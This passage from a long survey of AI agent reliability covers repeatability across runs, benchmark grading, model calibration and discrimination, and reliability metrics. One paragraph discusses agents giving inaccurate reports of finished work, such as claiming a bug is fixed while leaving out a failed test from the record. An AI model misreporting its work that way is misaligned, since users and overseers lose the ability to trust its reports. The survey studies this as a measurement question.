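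The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, and it adds some variation of its own. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent could therefore do identical work three times and get a mixed result. It is hard to say how often this happened in the main experiment, because 40 submissions are a small sample. In a separate check on individual criteria, the judge agreed with human graders on about 90% of decisions.

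MacAgentBench avoids this problem because fixed scripts check the final state of the computer, but its repeated attempts may not be identical. Fu and colleagues wrote or adapted 169 original tasks and made four variants of each, rewording the instruction and changing details such as file names and dates. They define pass^4 as success on all four attempts at a task. All their pass@4 and pass^4 values correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 169, not just out of the 676 variants, which suggests that the four attempts were one run of each variant. If so, the 26.6% of tasks on which Opus 4.6 had mixed results reflect both ordinary variation between runs and sensitivity to wording and details, and the benchmark cannot separate the two.

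A faulty grader can also make results consistent by failing every run of a task. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which presents a later agent with 69.2% accuracy on the same tasks, notes that the official grader gave no credit on 12 tasks involving the clock. If the same fault affected other agents, it lowered their accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 by up to 1.8 points each but did not change the mixed share.

### Strong models that barely vary

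Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a much narrower gap for leading models in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, which makes software for developers who use APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data and actions from one another. In one of their 467 tasks, a nightly data transfer has stopped because an access token expired. The agent must renew the token, fetch the current reading by the correct route, and return it with its reference number. Software checks the final state and the answer separately, and an attempt passes only if both are right.

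Wan and colleagues ran nineteen models five times on each task, using the same simple harness and a temperature of 1.0. That setting allows far more randomness than the zero that Rabanser and colleagues used where they could. Even so, the leading models' pass^5 scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their accuracy. For GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, the gap was 26.3 points, with a pass^5 of 42.2%. The best pass^5 score was 86.1%. No model solved more than 92.3% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so the model with the best pass^5 score had mixed results on at most about 6% of tasks.

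All 19 models scored within seven points of each other on pass@5, but their pass^5 scores spanned 44 points. Wan and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a range of about seven points, and they conclude that their ranking mostly reflects consistency. A small model would therefore be nearly as useful as a large one where retries are harmless and successes are easy to recognise.

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on a different kind of task. Their agents examine records of 90 breakdowns in online services built from many small programs, and name the component at fault. That component often logs few or no errors. In one case, a shopping-cart program logged hundreds of refused connections, while the broken inventory service logged no errors because requests had stopped reaching it.

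Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol three times on every case with each of two harnesses, Codex and a simple agent that queries the records as a database. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for Luna to 87.0% for Sol with Codex, and from 68.5% to 84.1% with the database agent. Most of the improvement was in repeatability. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, while the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, or from about 30 cases to six or seven. Luna could find nearly as many of the faults as Sol, but an engineer could not count on it to find a particular fault in any one run.

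Luna's results also show that a single run can be misleading. Its three runs with Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so running each system only once might have ranked two of them in the wrong order. Sol's three runs with Codex were closer together, all between 86.7% and 87.8%.

Several features of these benchmarks help explain the narrow gaps. On the single-step tasks of APIFlow-Bench, 18 of the 19 models reach at least 88% accuracy, which leaves little room for variation. Wan and colleagues also included a single-step task only if a weaker model solved it in at least three of ten attempts. They required that the agent be able to discover every necessary step from the documentation or an error message, which removes many of the ambiguities that might lead an agent to guess differently each time.

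Results on APIFlow-Bench are consistent partly because models fail some tasks every time. Every model failed 18 of the multi-step tasks in all 95 attempts. Each of these tasks has a reference solution, but the grader checks steps that the shortened instruction does not mention. They make up about 4% of the benchmark and perhaps a third of the best models' failures. Other failures are also concentrated in a few areas. Among the 20-step tasks, the longest in the benchmark, Wan and colleagues excluded the two groups with most of the unsolved tasks and counted 219 failed runs in the rest. In 169 of these runs, the agent put the system into the correct state but then returned a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of the 169 came from two of the simulated systems.

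The same clustering appears within long tasks. Pooled over all models, the pass rate was 93% on single steps and 74% on 20-step tasks outside those two groups. If each step had failed independently at its usual rate, the pass rate on those 20-step tasks would have been 41%. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations: the grader does not recheck every intermediate step, and a model that handles the early steps in a given system tends to handle the later ones.

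Sol's results suggest that a model's consistency varies between benchmarks. On ShellBench, its accuracy falls from 61.4% to 45.8% when all three attempts must succeed, a loss of almost 16 points. On the service breakdowns, also run three times, 7% to 8% of cases had both successes and failures, which implies a loss of only about two to five points. The breakdowns may suit the model better. They also have one correct answer that software can match by name, whereas a ShellBench attempt must meet a list of criteria, as assessed by a judge that sometimes changes its verdict.

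### Sixteen answers to elementary questions

All of these tasks involve tools, files or long records, so some of the variation may come from the agent's environment. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this source of variation by using 544 elementary questions that a model answers in a single turn without tools. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

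The questions come in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. The strictest score, family pass^4, counts a family as solved only if the model answers all four questions correctly in all four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers.

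Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five had accuracies between 96% and 98%, and their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the model with the highest score as GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues chart 12 models, ranging from cheap, fast ones to the companies' best. The lowest family pass^4 among these was 18.6%, yet all 12 scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, which measures what a model can do at its best.

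Getting 16 out of 16 is a severe requirement, so a score of 92.4% is better than it may look for questions this easy. If a model with 98% accuracy made its errors independently, it would answer all 16 questions correctly only 72% of the time. Astra does much better than that because its errors cluster in a few families, with about ten containing at least one error. If Astra's accuracy is near the top of the range, at 98%, it would give about 44 wrong answers in four runs of the whole exam, or roughly four per failing family. That number could come from one question that the model gets wrong every time or two that it gets wrong half the time, and the averages do not show which. In the first case, the model is consistent on each question but fails on a particular wording or picture, so asking again would not help.

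The exam also overstates how often models fail at simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also selected for questions where a failure would look absurd. A random sample of easy questions would presumably produce far fewer errors.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less on questions about pictures than on questions about text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that if a model misreads a sign, for example, even careful reasoning will start from the wrong letters.

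More reasoning has uneven effects on the agent benchmarks as well. On ShellBench, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort added 19.1 points to Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy and 4.2 points to Astra's, but lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's by 4.1. In Bi and colleagues' study of service breakdowns, extra effort added two to four points, and runs took 1.5 to 4 times as long. These results measure only single-run accuracy, so they do not show whether an agent that reasons for longer also repeats its successes more often.

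Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release, but gives no figures. Some improvement was to be expected because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in May and June 2026. A question that qualified because a model answered it wrong once in four attempts will often look easier the next time, even if the model has not changed. This effect would be strongest for the five models used in the selection, and it cannot account for all of the difference between them and later models. Google is now inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, to keep the exam difficult.

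## Whether models know when they will succeed

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its work after finishing. Newer models were better calibrated, but their discrimination had not improved to match. This test covers only one of several abilities that are easy to confuse. A model might recognise whether an answer it has just given is right but be unable to predict, before starting a long task, whether it will succeed. An agent might also misjudge or misreport the result of a task it has finished. Users depend on these abilities when they decide whether to believe an answer, hand over a job or accept the finished work.

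### How researchers obtain a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 when it answers. This works with any model, including those that companies offer only as an online service, and it costs almost nothing. But the rating is itself generated text, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the model's uncertainty. Some models also use only a small part of the scale. On the paper's multiple-choice questions, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ratings were either near 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, or above 80%.

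At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of "B" can serve as its confidence in B. Companies often restrict access to these token probabilities, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues point to evidence that training on human feedback distorts them. When the answer is free text, the probability is split among many phrasings of the same answer. For an agent, token probabilities provide little information about the run as a whole, since a model can assign a very high probability to each command while repairing the wrong part of a program.

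One can also ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence estimate. This multiplies the compute needed and misses any error that the model makes every time. Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models predicted success or failure on 100 programming tasks. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those.

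Before a model attempts a task, there is no answer to examine or compare, so researchers usually ask it to state its chance of success as a number. A reasoning model could solve the task before giving that number, so Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, switched off hidden reasoning when they asked for predictions on short tasks.

### Confidence in single answers

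*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figures, based on 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and the answers are grouped by confidence. The exam's calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so large gaps count for more than in the usual measure. Eight models answered 2.7% to 13.4% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors between 73% and 89%.

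The way the questions were chosen probably exaggerated this overconfidence. A question was accepted only if leading models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. This filter removes questions that models answer confidently and correctly but keeps those they answer confidently and wrongly.

By August 2025, calibration errors on the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) ranged from 34% to 89%. Two models with almost the same accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, had errors of 72% and 34%, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they judge whether their answers are correct.

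*HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, reports results for models available in early 2026. Each model answered every text-only question five times.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 40% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 45% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 55% | 39% | 46% |
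| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 56% | 48% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 56% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 66% | 38% | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 73% | 29% | 63% |

Correcting the exam lowered every model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points. On the questions where the reviewers had changed the wording or the answer key, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63% to 28%. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions came from the exam's mistakes.

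The calibration errors are clearly lower than those of early 2025, but part of the drop follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that reported 96% confidence on every question would have an error of 91% if it answered 5% correctly and 56% if it answered 40% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's results on the original questions match what such a model would produce. Higher accuracy alone does not explain the results of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, because given their accuracy and calibration error, neither can have reported an average confidence above 80%.

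Calibration error is also not a measure of accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time, which gives it a calibration error of zero. A model that always answers correctly but reports 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score, which also depends on discrimination. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions in four categories and kept them private. Some required mathematics or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The last category was practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered all the questions three times. Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that.

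Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, 0.103. Within the GPT-5 family, the lowest reasoning effort gave the worst result (0.141), while standard and high effort gave similar results (0.117 and 0.121). Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, came last with 0.367.

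The researchers also had one volunteer answer the questions with internet access and one minute for each. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, almost the same as the best models', but the volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reporting one's average accuracy as the confidence on every question would give a Brier score of 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. Both did better than that, so both could tell some of their right answers from their wrong ones, but the volunteer beat the constant forecast by much more. A single person is a weak baseline, but *GRACE* (2025), which compares older models with human quiz teams, supports the same conclusion. Even the strongest models it tested were less confident than people when right and more confident when wrong.

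### Answering or abstaining

A user who never sees a confidence score can still benefit if the model declines to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without tools and with instructions that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A second model grades the answers, marking "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and a statement of uncertainty as an abstention.

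The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so a model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

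When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a positive net score. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

Leading scores have risen a great deal since then. The table adds later results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in April and September 2026, and from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 edition that omits questions that had become too easy. Where a leaderboard gives only two of the values, the others are calculated from those two.

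| Model and edition | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

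Up to September, these gains came mostly from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but when it lacks the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* likewise attributes an earlier jump to a net score of 13 mainly to higher accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to newer models because the questions they still miss are presumably the hardest, and a false belief may be hard to recognise on those questions.

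There is good evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon has made progress in discrimination, which means telling the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. It gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1, but about 93% of its definite answers are correct, compared with about 76% of Fable's. Declining questions at random would not raise that share. No model in the test answers more than 68% of the questions correctly, so Carbon would probably have been wrong on most of the questions it declined.

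A low hallucination rate alone would not show that a model knows when it will succeed. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It presumably declined almost every question it could not answer, and perhaps many that it could. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most advanced model, has the lowest rate on the new edition, at 4%. But it is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may be declining many that it could answer.

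### Predictions before and during a task

To predict success on a task, a model has to estimate what it can do as well as what it knows. Barkan and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

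Newer and more capable models were generally no better at predicting whether they would succeed. Only the Claude models showed a trend: the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at telling tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. They started from a low base, and most of them were still worse at telling these tasks apart than several GPT and Llama models.

In a second experiment, models received nine job offers in a row. Each job was a Python task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the experimenters chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The models saw the results of the jobs they had taken. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the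 offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

Sonnet's discrimination did not improve over the nine offers. It made money because it began to decline the jobs it rated as less promising. It could have done this from the start, but it was accepting too many jobs. Overconfidence can therefore keep a model from using whatever discrimination it has, if the model itself decides when to act. The experiment also supports using the probabilities that models state. All the models' choices were roughly rational given the chances they reported, which would be surprising if those numbers were unrelated to their decisions.

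Barkan and colleagues then had ten models work on 499 longer software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and asked each model for a new estimate of its chance of success after every tool call. Most models did not give better estimates as they learned more about the task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. For just four of the ten models, estimates made after the work told successes from failures significantly better than estimates made after the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

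Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the run instead. At three points in each run, they had a copy of the same model judge the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, when the true success rate was 27%. But it fell somewhat further on runs that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). At three quarters the AUROC was 0.52. The prompt may explain some of the contrast with the Sonnet models, since the researchers asked the judge to look for signs of confusion. The wording of the request seems to affect a model's stated confidence much more than its ability to tell good runs from bad ones.

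### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models estimate success better after a task, when they can inspect the work, than before it. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. One copy of the model estimated the chance of success before the run, given the code and the problem description. Another copy read the finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a further variant, the reviewer had to look for bugs first. The table shows the average prediction, with the AUROC in brackets.

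| Model | Actual success | Before the run | After the run | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work than before starting it. With 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change may reassure the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer saw tidy code that used such a name and estimated 82%, but the change failed.

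Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model, at about twice the cost. In a library catalogue project, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that fetched an extra field from the database. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it correctly noticed that a later function would drop the field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence equally on good and bad changes, so it did not help the model tell them apart.

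These reviewers could read the code but not run it, so that they would not see the test results. A developer would normally let an agent run its own tests, which ought to help it judge its work. But the agents that Barkan and colleagues tested used tools as they worked, and most were not significantly more accurate at judging their finished work than at judging their chances after the first step.

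In ordinary use, an agent ends with a message saying, for example, that the bug is fixed, without giving a probability that this is true. If the claim is false, the agent may have misjudged its work, or its record may show a failed test that the message leaves out. Checking the final state of the computer exposes the false claim in both cases, but telling them apart requires comparing the message with the record. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study had not done the work and had no failure to conceal, so their results suggest that poor judgement is enough to cause many false claims. The results don't show how often agents leave out failures they have seen. Reports can also be wrong when the work is right, as they were in many of the failed 20-step runs on APIFlow-Bench.

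Even when a model's confidence is informative, its explanations can fail to convey that confidence to readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares the confidence of three older models with that of people who read their explanations. GPT-3.5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, but readers' confidence did so with an AUROC of only 0.59. When the experimenters rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, the readers' AUROC rose to about 0.69.

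### Finding ten failures among 100 tasks

Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks, and its user has time to review 20. If the agent reports 90% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user has to pick 20 at random and will find two of the ten failures on average. The other eight remain among the 80 unreviewed results, the same 10% failure rate as before.

Now suppose the agent reports 98% confidence on 20 of the tasks and 99% on the other 80, and that eight of the ten failures are among the 20. It is badly overconfident about those 20 tasks, since it completed only 12 of them, but a user who reviews them still finds all but two of the failures. If the agent had reported 60% and 97.5% instead, it would have been calibrated, and the user would have reviewed the same tasks. The user could also have worked out that about two failures were left and decided whether that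 was acceptable.

Catching eight out of ten failures takes very good discrimination. The next table gives the average number of failures among the 20 tasks with the lowest confidence, assuming that confidence follows one bell curve for successes and another of equal width for failures.

| AUROC | Failures found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 0.64 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 5.7 |
| 0.92 | 8.1 |

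With the discrimination that Kaddour and colleagues measured, a user would find two to four of the ten failures, which is hardly enough to justify asking for a confidence score. With an AUROC of 0.80, which the top agent on Princeton University's GAIA page achieved, the user would find almost six.

### Calibration has improved more clearly

The evidence for better calibration comes from Rabanser and colleagues' results for newer agents and from lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, though some of those lower errors reflect higher accuracy. Newer models appear less overconfident, but GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 still overestimated their success on difficult repairs by more than 30 points.

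Calibration is also easier to fix than discrimination. Given a record of past predictions and outcomes, anyone can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into actual success rates. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews, reducing the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The conversion keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Most of the corrected ratings must therefore be fairly close to the model's average success rate of 35%, and a user learns little from them about any particular task. Improving discrimination requires information about the individual task or run, which rescaling the ratings cannot add.

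The evidence for better discrimination is less consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon's selective answers are the strongest example, and the trend among Claude models on short Python tasks is another. Both involve single-step work. On long software tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks typically did not discriminate better, and the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, all from late 2025, discriminated at close to chance. Neither study includes Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether a model that has learned to decline factual questions it cannot answer would also recognise when it is about to get a software repair wrong.

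## Whether the gap comes partly from the measures

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability could come from how researchers score the two. Princeton University's policy submission *RFC AI Agent Security* makes the strongest claim about the gap, that it widens as agents become more capable.

1. Agents have become much more accurate.
2. Their measured reliability has risen only a little.
3. The reliability measures do not depend on accuracy.
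4. Greater capability therefore does not bring matching gains in reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues state the third step explicitly, describing their twelve metrics as independent of raw accuracy. As a test of this claim, the table divides the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker into three groups by accuracy and shows each group's average scores.

| Agents | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Brier-based score | AUROC | Rewording |
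|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four least accurate | 29% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Middle seven | 57% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Four most accurate | 78% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The first two steps are sound. Accuracy differs by 49 points between the top and bottom groups, while overall reliability differs by only 0.13. The third step fails in two opposite directions.

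### Consistency and borderline tasks

For a single task graded pass or fail, outcome consistency depends only on the success rate, p. The score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. The score is lowest at a 50% success rate and rises toward either extreme.

The preprint's formula was an attempt to remove this dependence on accuracy, and the corrected version makes no adjustment for it.

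In the tracker, outcome consistency follows a U shape as accuracy rises. An agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one with 50.3% has 0.55, and one with 79.0% has 0.87. Across all 15 agents, outcome consistency correlates only moderately with accuracy (0.43) but strongly with how far accuracy is from 50% (0.78). *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Mehta in which consistency tends to rise with accuracy across models, as one would expect among agents that solve more than half of their tasks.

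The mixed results across GAIA's difficulty levels, where some models were more consistent on harder questions and others less, also fit this U. A weak agent that solves half of the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones becomes more consistent as difficulty increases, moving up the left side of the U. If a strong agent solves nearly all the easy questions but only half of the hard ones, it moves down the right side and becomes less consistent.

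A simple example shows how this can hide progress. Suppose an agent's chance of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is its ability and d is the task's difficulty. A benchmark has five tasks, with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and a new agent has an ability of 2, up from 0 for the previous agent.

| Difficulty | Success, old agent | Consistency, old agent | Success, new agent | Consistency, new agent |
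|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98% | 0.93 | 99.8% | 0.99 |
| −2 | 88% | 0.58 | 98% | 0.93 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 88% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.58 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.93 | 12% | 0.58 |
| Average | 50% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.62 |

The new agent is better at every task and its accuracy is 20 points higher, but its consistency has hardly changed. It usually succeeds at the task the old agent passed about half the time, but it now passes about half the time on a task the old agent nearly always failed. Pass^5, which measures repeatable success, rises from 29% to 49% in this example, about as much as accuracy. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect that gain because it counts repeatable failure the same as repeatable success.

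Consistency catches up once few borderline tasks remain. Raising ability from 4 to 6 lifts accuracy from 87% to 97% and consistency from 0.70 to 0.90. But researchers tend to replace a benchmark before agents get that far. If they raise every task's difficulty by 2 each time ability rises by 2, accuracy stays at 50% and consistency at 0.60, however good the agents become. Rabanser and colleagues used the same two benchmarks throughout, so replacement cannot explain their trend. Replacement does matter when comparing an old model's consistency on an old benchmark with a new model's on a new one.

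Real agents seem to go through a similar turnover. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training on 507 business tasks in five areas, such as bookings and banking support. Average success rose in every area, by 4 to 14.5 points. Many tasks moved into the high-success range, while some that the model had rarely solved moved into the middle range, where results vary most.

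### Adjusting consistency for accuracy

One can compare consistency across agents of different accuracy by looking at the benchmark as a whole. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a single result into a part from differences between tasks and a part from variation between runs of the same task. The two parts add up to P(1 − P), where P is the agent's overall accuracy. Whatever the agent's accuracy, the share from differences between tasks is 1 if it solves the same tasks on every run and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every task.

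Estimating this share from the tracker requires correcting for an upward bias that comes from having only five runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for outcome consistency, but all five runs sometimes agree, and the average score is 0.2. The expected score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score. Correcting for this widens the tracker's range for outcome consistency from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84, so the published scores understate the differences between agents by a fifth. Milletarì and Kundu describe a similar upward bias in pass^k when researchers raise the observed success rate to the kth power.

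After that correction, differences between tasks account for about 55% of the variance for the four least accurate agents, 57% for the middle seven and 71% for the four most accurate. These figures are rough because the tracker pools two benchmarks. They suggest that the best agents are more consistent than their accuracy alone would imply, which is some evidence against the strong claim.

### How accuracy raises the predictability score

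Predictability errs the other way. Across the 15 agents, its Brier-based score has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy.

An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task would get a Brier-based score of 0.59 if it solved half of them. A successor that solved 80% with the same reported confidence would score 0.83. As with the calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, an overconfident agent's score improves with accuracy alone, even if the agent is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

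The most accurate group leads the least accurate by 0.13 in overall reliability, and about three quarters of that lead comes from the Brier-based score. Without that score, the measured improvement would have been even smaller. Outcome consistency can exaggerate the gap by hiding progress, but the Brier-based score can understate it, because it can rise even when an agent has not gained self-knowledge.

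A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open peer review, strongly recommends accepting the preprint but asks for an analysis of correlations among its twelve metrics, because averaging correlated metrics counts the same property more than once. The reviewer also objects to weighting the metrics equally, since a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures.

AUROC does not reward accuracy in this way, because it does not depend on how many successes and failures there are. It is higher for the middle group than for the least accurate agents, but no higher for the most accurate ones.

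### Accuracy also measures repeatability

The first step uses accuracy to measure capability, but accuracy rises both when an agent learns to do something new and when it succeeds more regularly at tasks it could already do. The tracker's headline comparison uses accuracy for capability, while its commentary on consistency uses pass@k.

In Milletarì and Kundu's experiment, the trained model clearly outperformed the version without the training on single runs. The two no longer differed significantly on pass@5, and they were almost the same on pass@20. The training had mostly taught the model to succeed more consistently on tasks it could already solve some of the time. This was largely a gain in reliability, but if only accuracy is recorded, it looks like a gain in capability that reliability might fail to match. On some newer benchmarks, strong and weak models solve nearly the same tasks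 at least once, which suggests that they too differ largely in reliability.

### Small samples, ceilings and wrong answer keys

Even a well-chosen measure gives uncertain results on 26 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of measured accuracy as

(variance of the true success rates + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

for M tasks with N runs each. More runs shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which is far too confident.

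The formula gives a standard error of about 8.5 points for GPT-5.2's 60.3% accuracy on τ-bench, so its accuracy on similar airline tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. The standard error is between 0.06 and 0.08 for its outcome consistency of 0.795, and roughly 0.1 for its AUROC of 0.567, which is therefore consistent with both guessing and moderately good discrimination. These errors apply to airline tasks in general. For the 26 tasks alone, the error in accuracy is closer to two points. Comparisons between agents are also more precise because all of them attempted the same tasks. However, adding more agents does not make the trend much more certain, because anything unusual about those tasks would affect every agent's results.

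GAIA has 165 questions, so its scores are steadier, and it shows most clearly that reliability lags behind capability. Small samples are a good reason to distrust the ranking of individual agents on τ-bench, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Robustness scores have too little room to improve. The four least accurate agents average 0.91, so a successor with perfect robustness would gain only 0.03 in overall reliability. The ratio of accuracy with faults to accuracy without them also depends on how accurate the agent is to begin with. A five-point drop in accuracy under faults gives a score of 0.75 to an agent that starts at 20% and 0.94 to one that starts at 80%.

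Errors in a benchmark's answer key make agents look overconfident, as τ-bench showed, and this effect grows as agents improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong and an agent confidently answers those questions correctly. These mismarked answers make up a tenth of its recorded failures when its measured accuracy is 50%, and a third when it is 85%. If the agent's true AUROC stays at 0.80, its measured AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.70, because the agent is as confident in the mismarked answers as in those marked correct. Rabanser and colleagues removed the known faulty tasks from τ-bench but used all 165 GAIA questions. It is unclear how many of GAIA's answers are wrong, and therefore whether such errors explain part of the stagnation in discrimination on that benchmark.

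### Three meanings of "matching"

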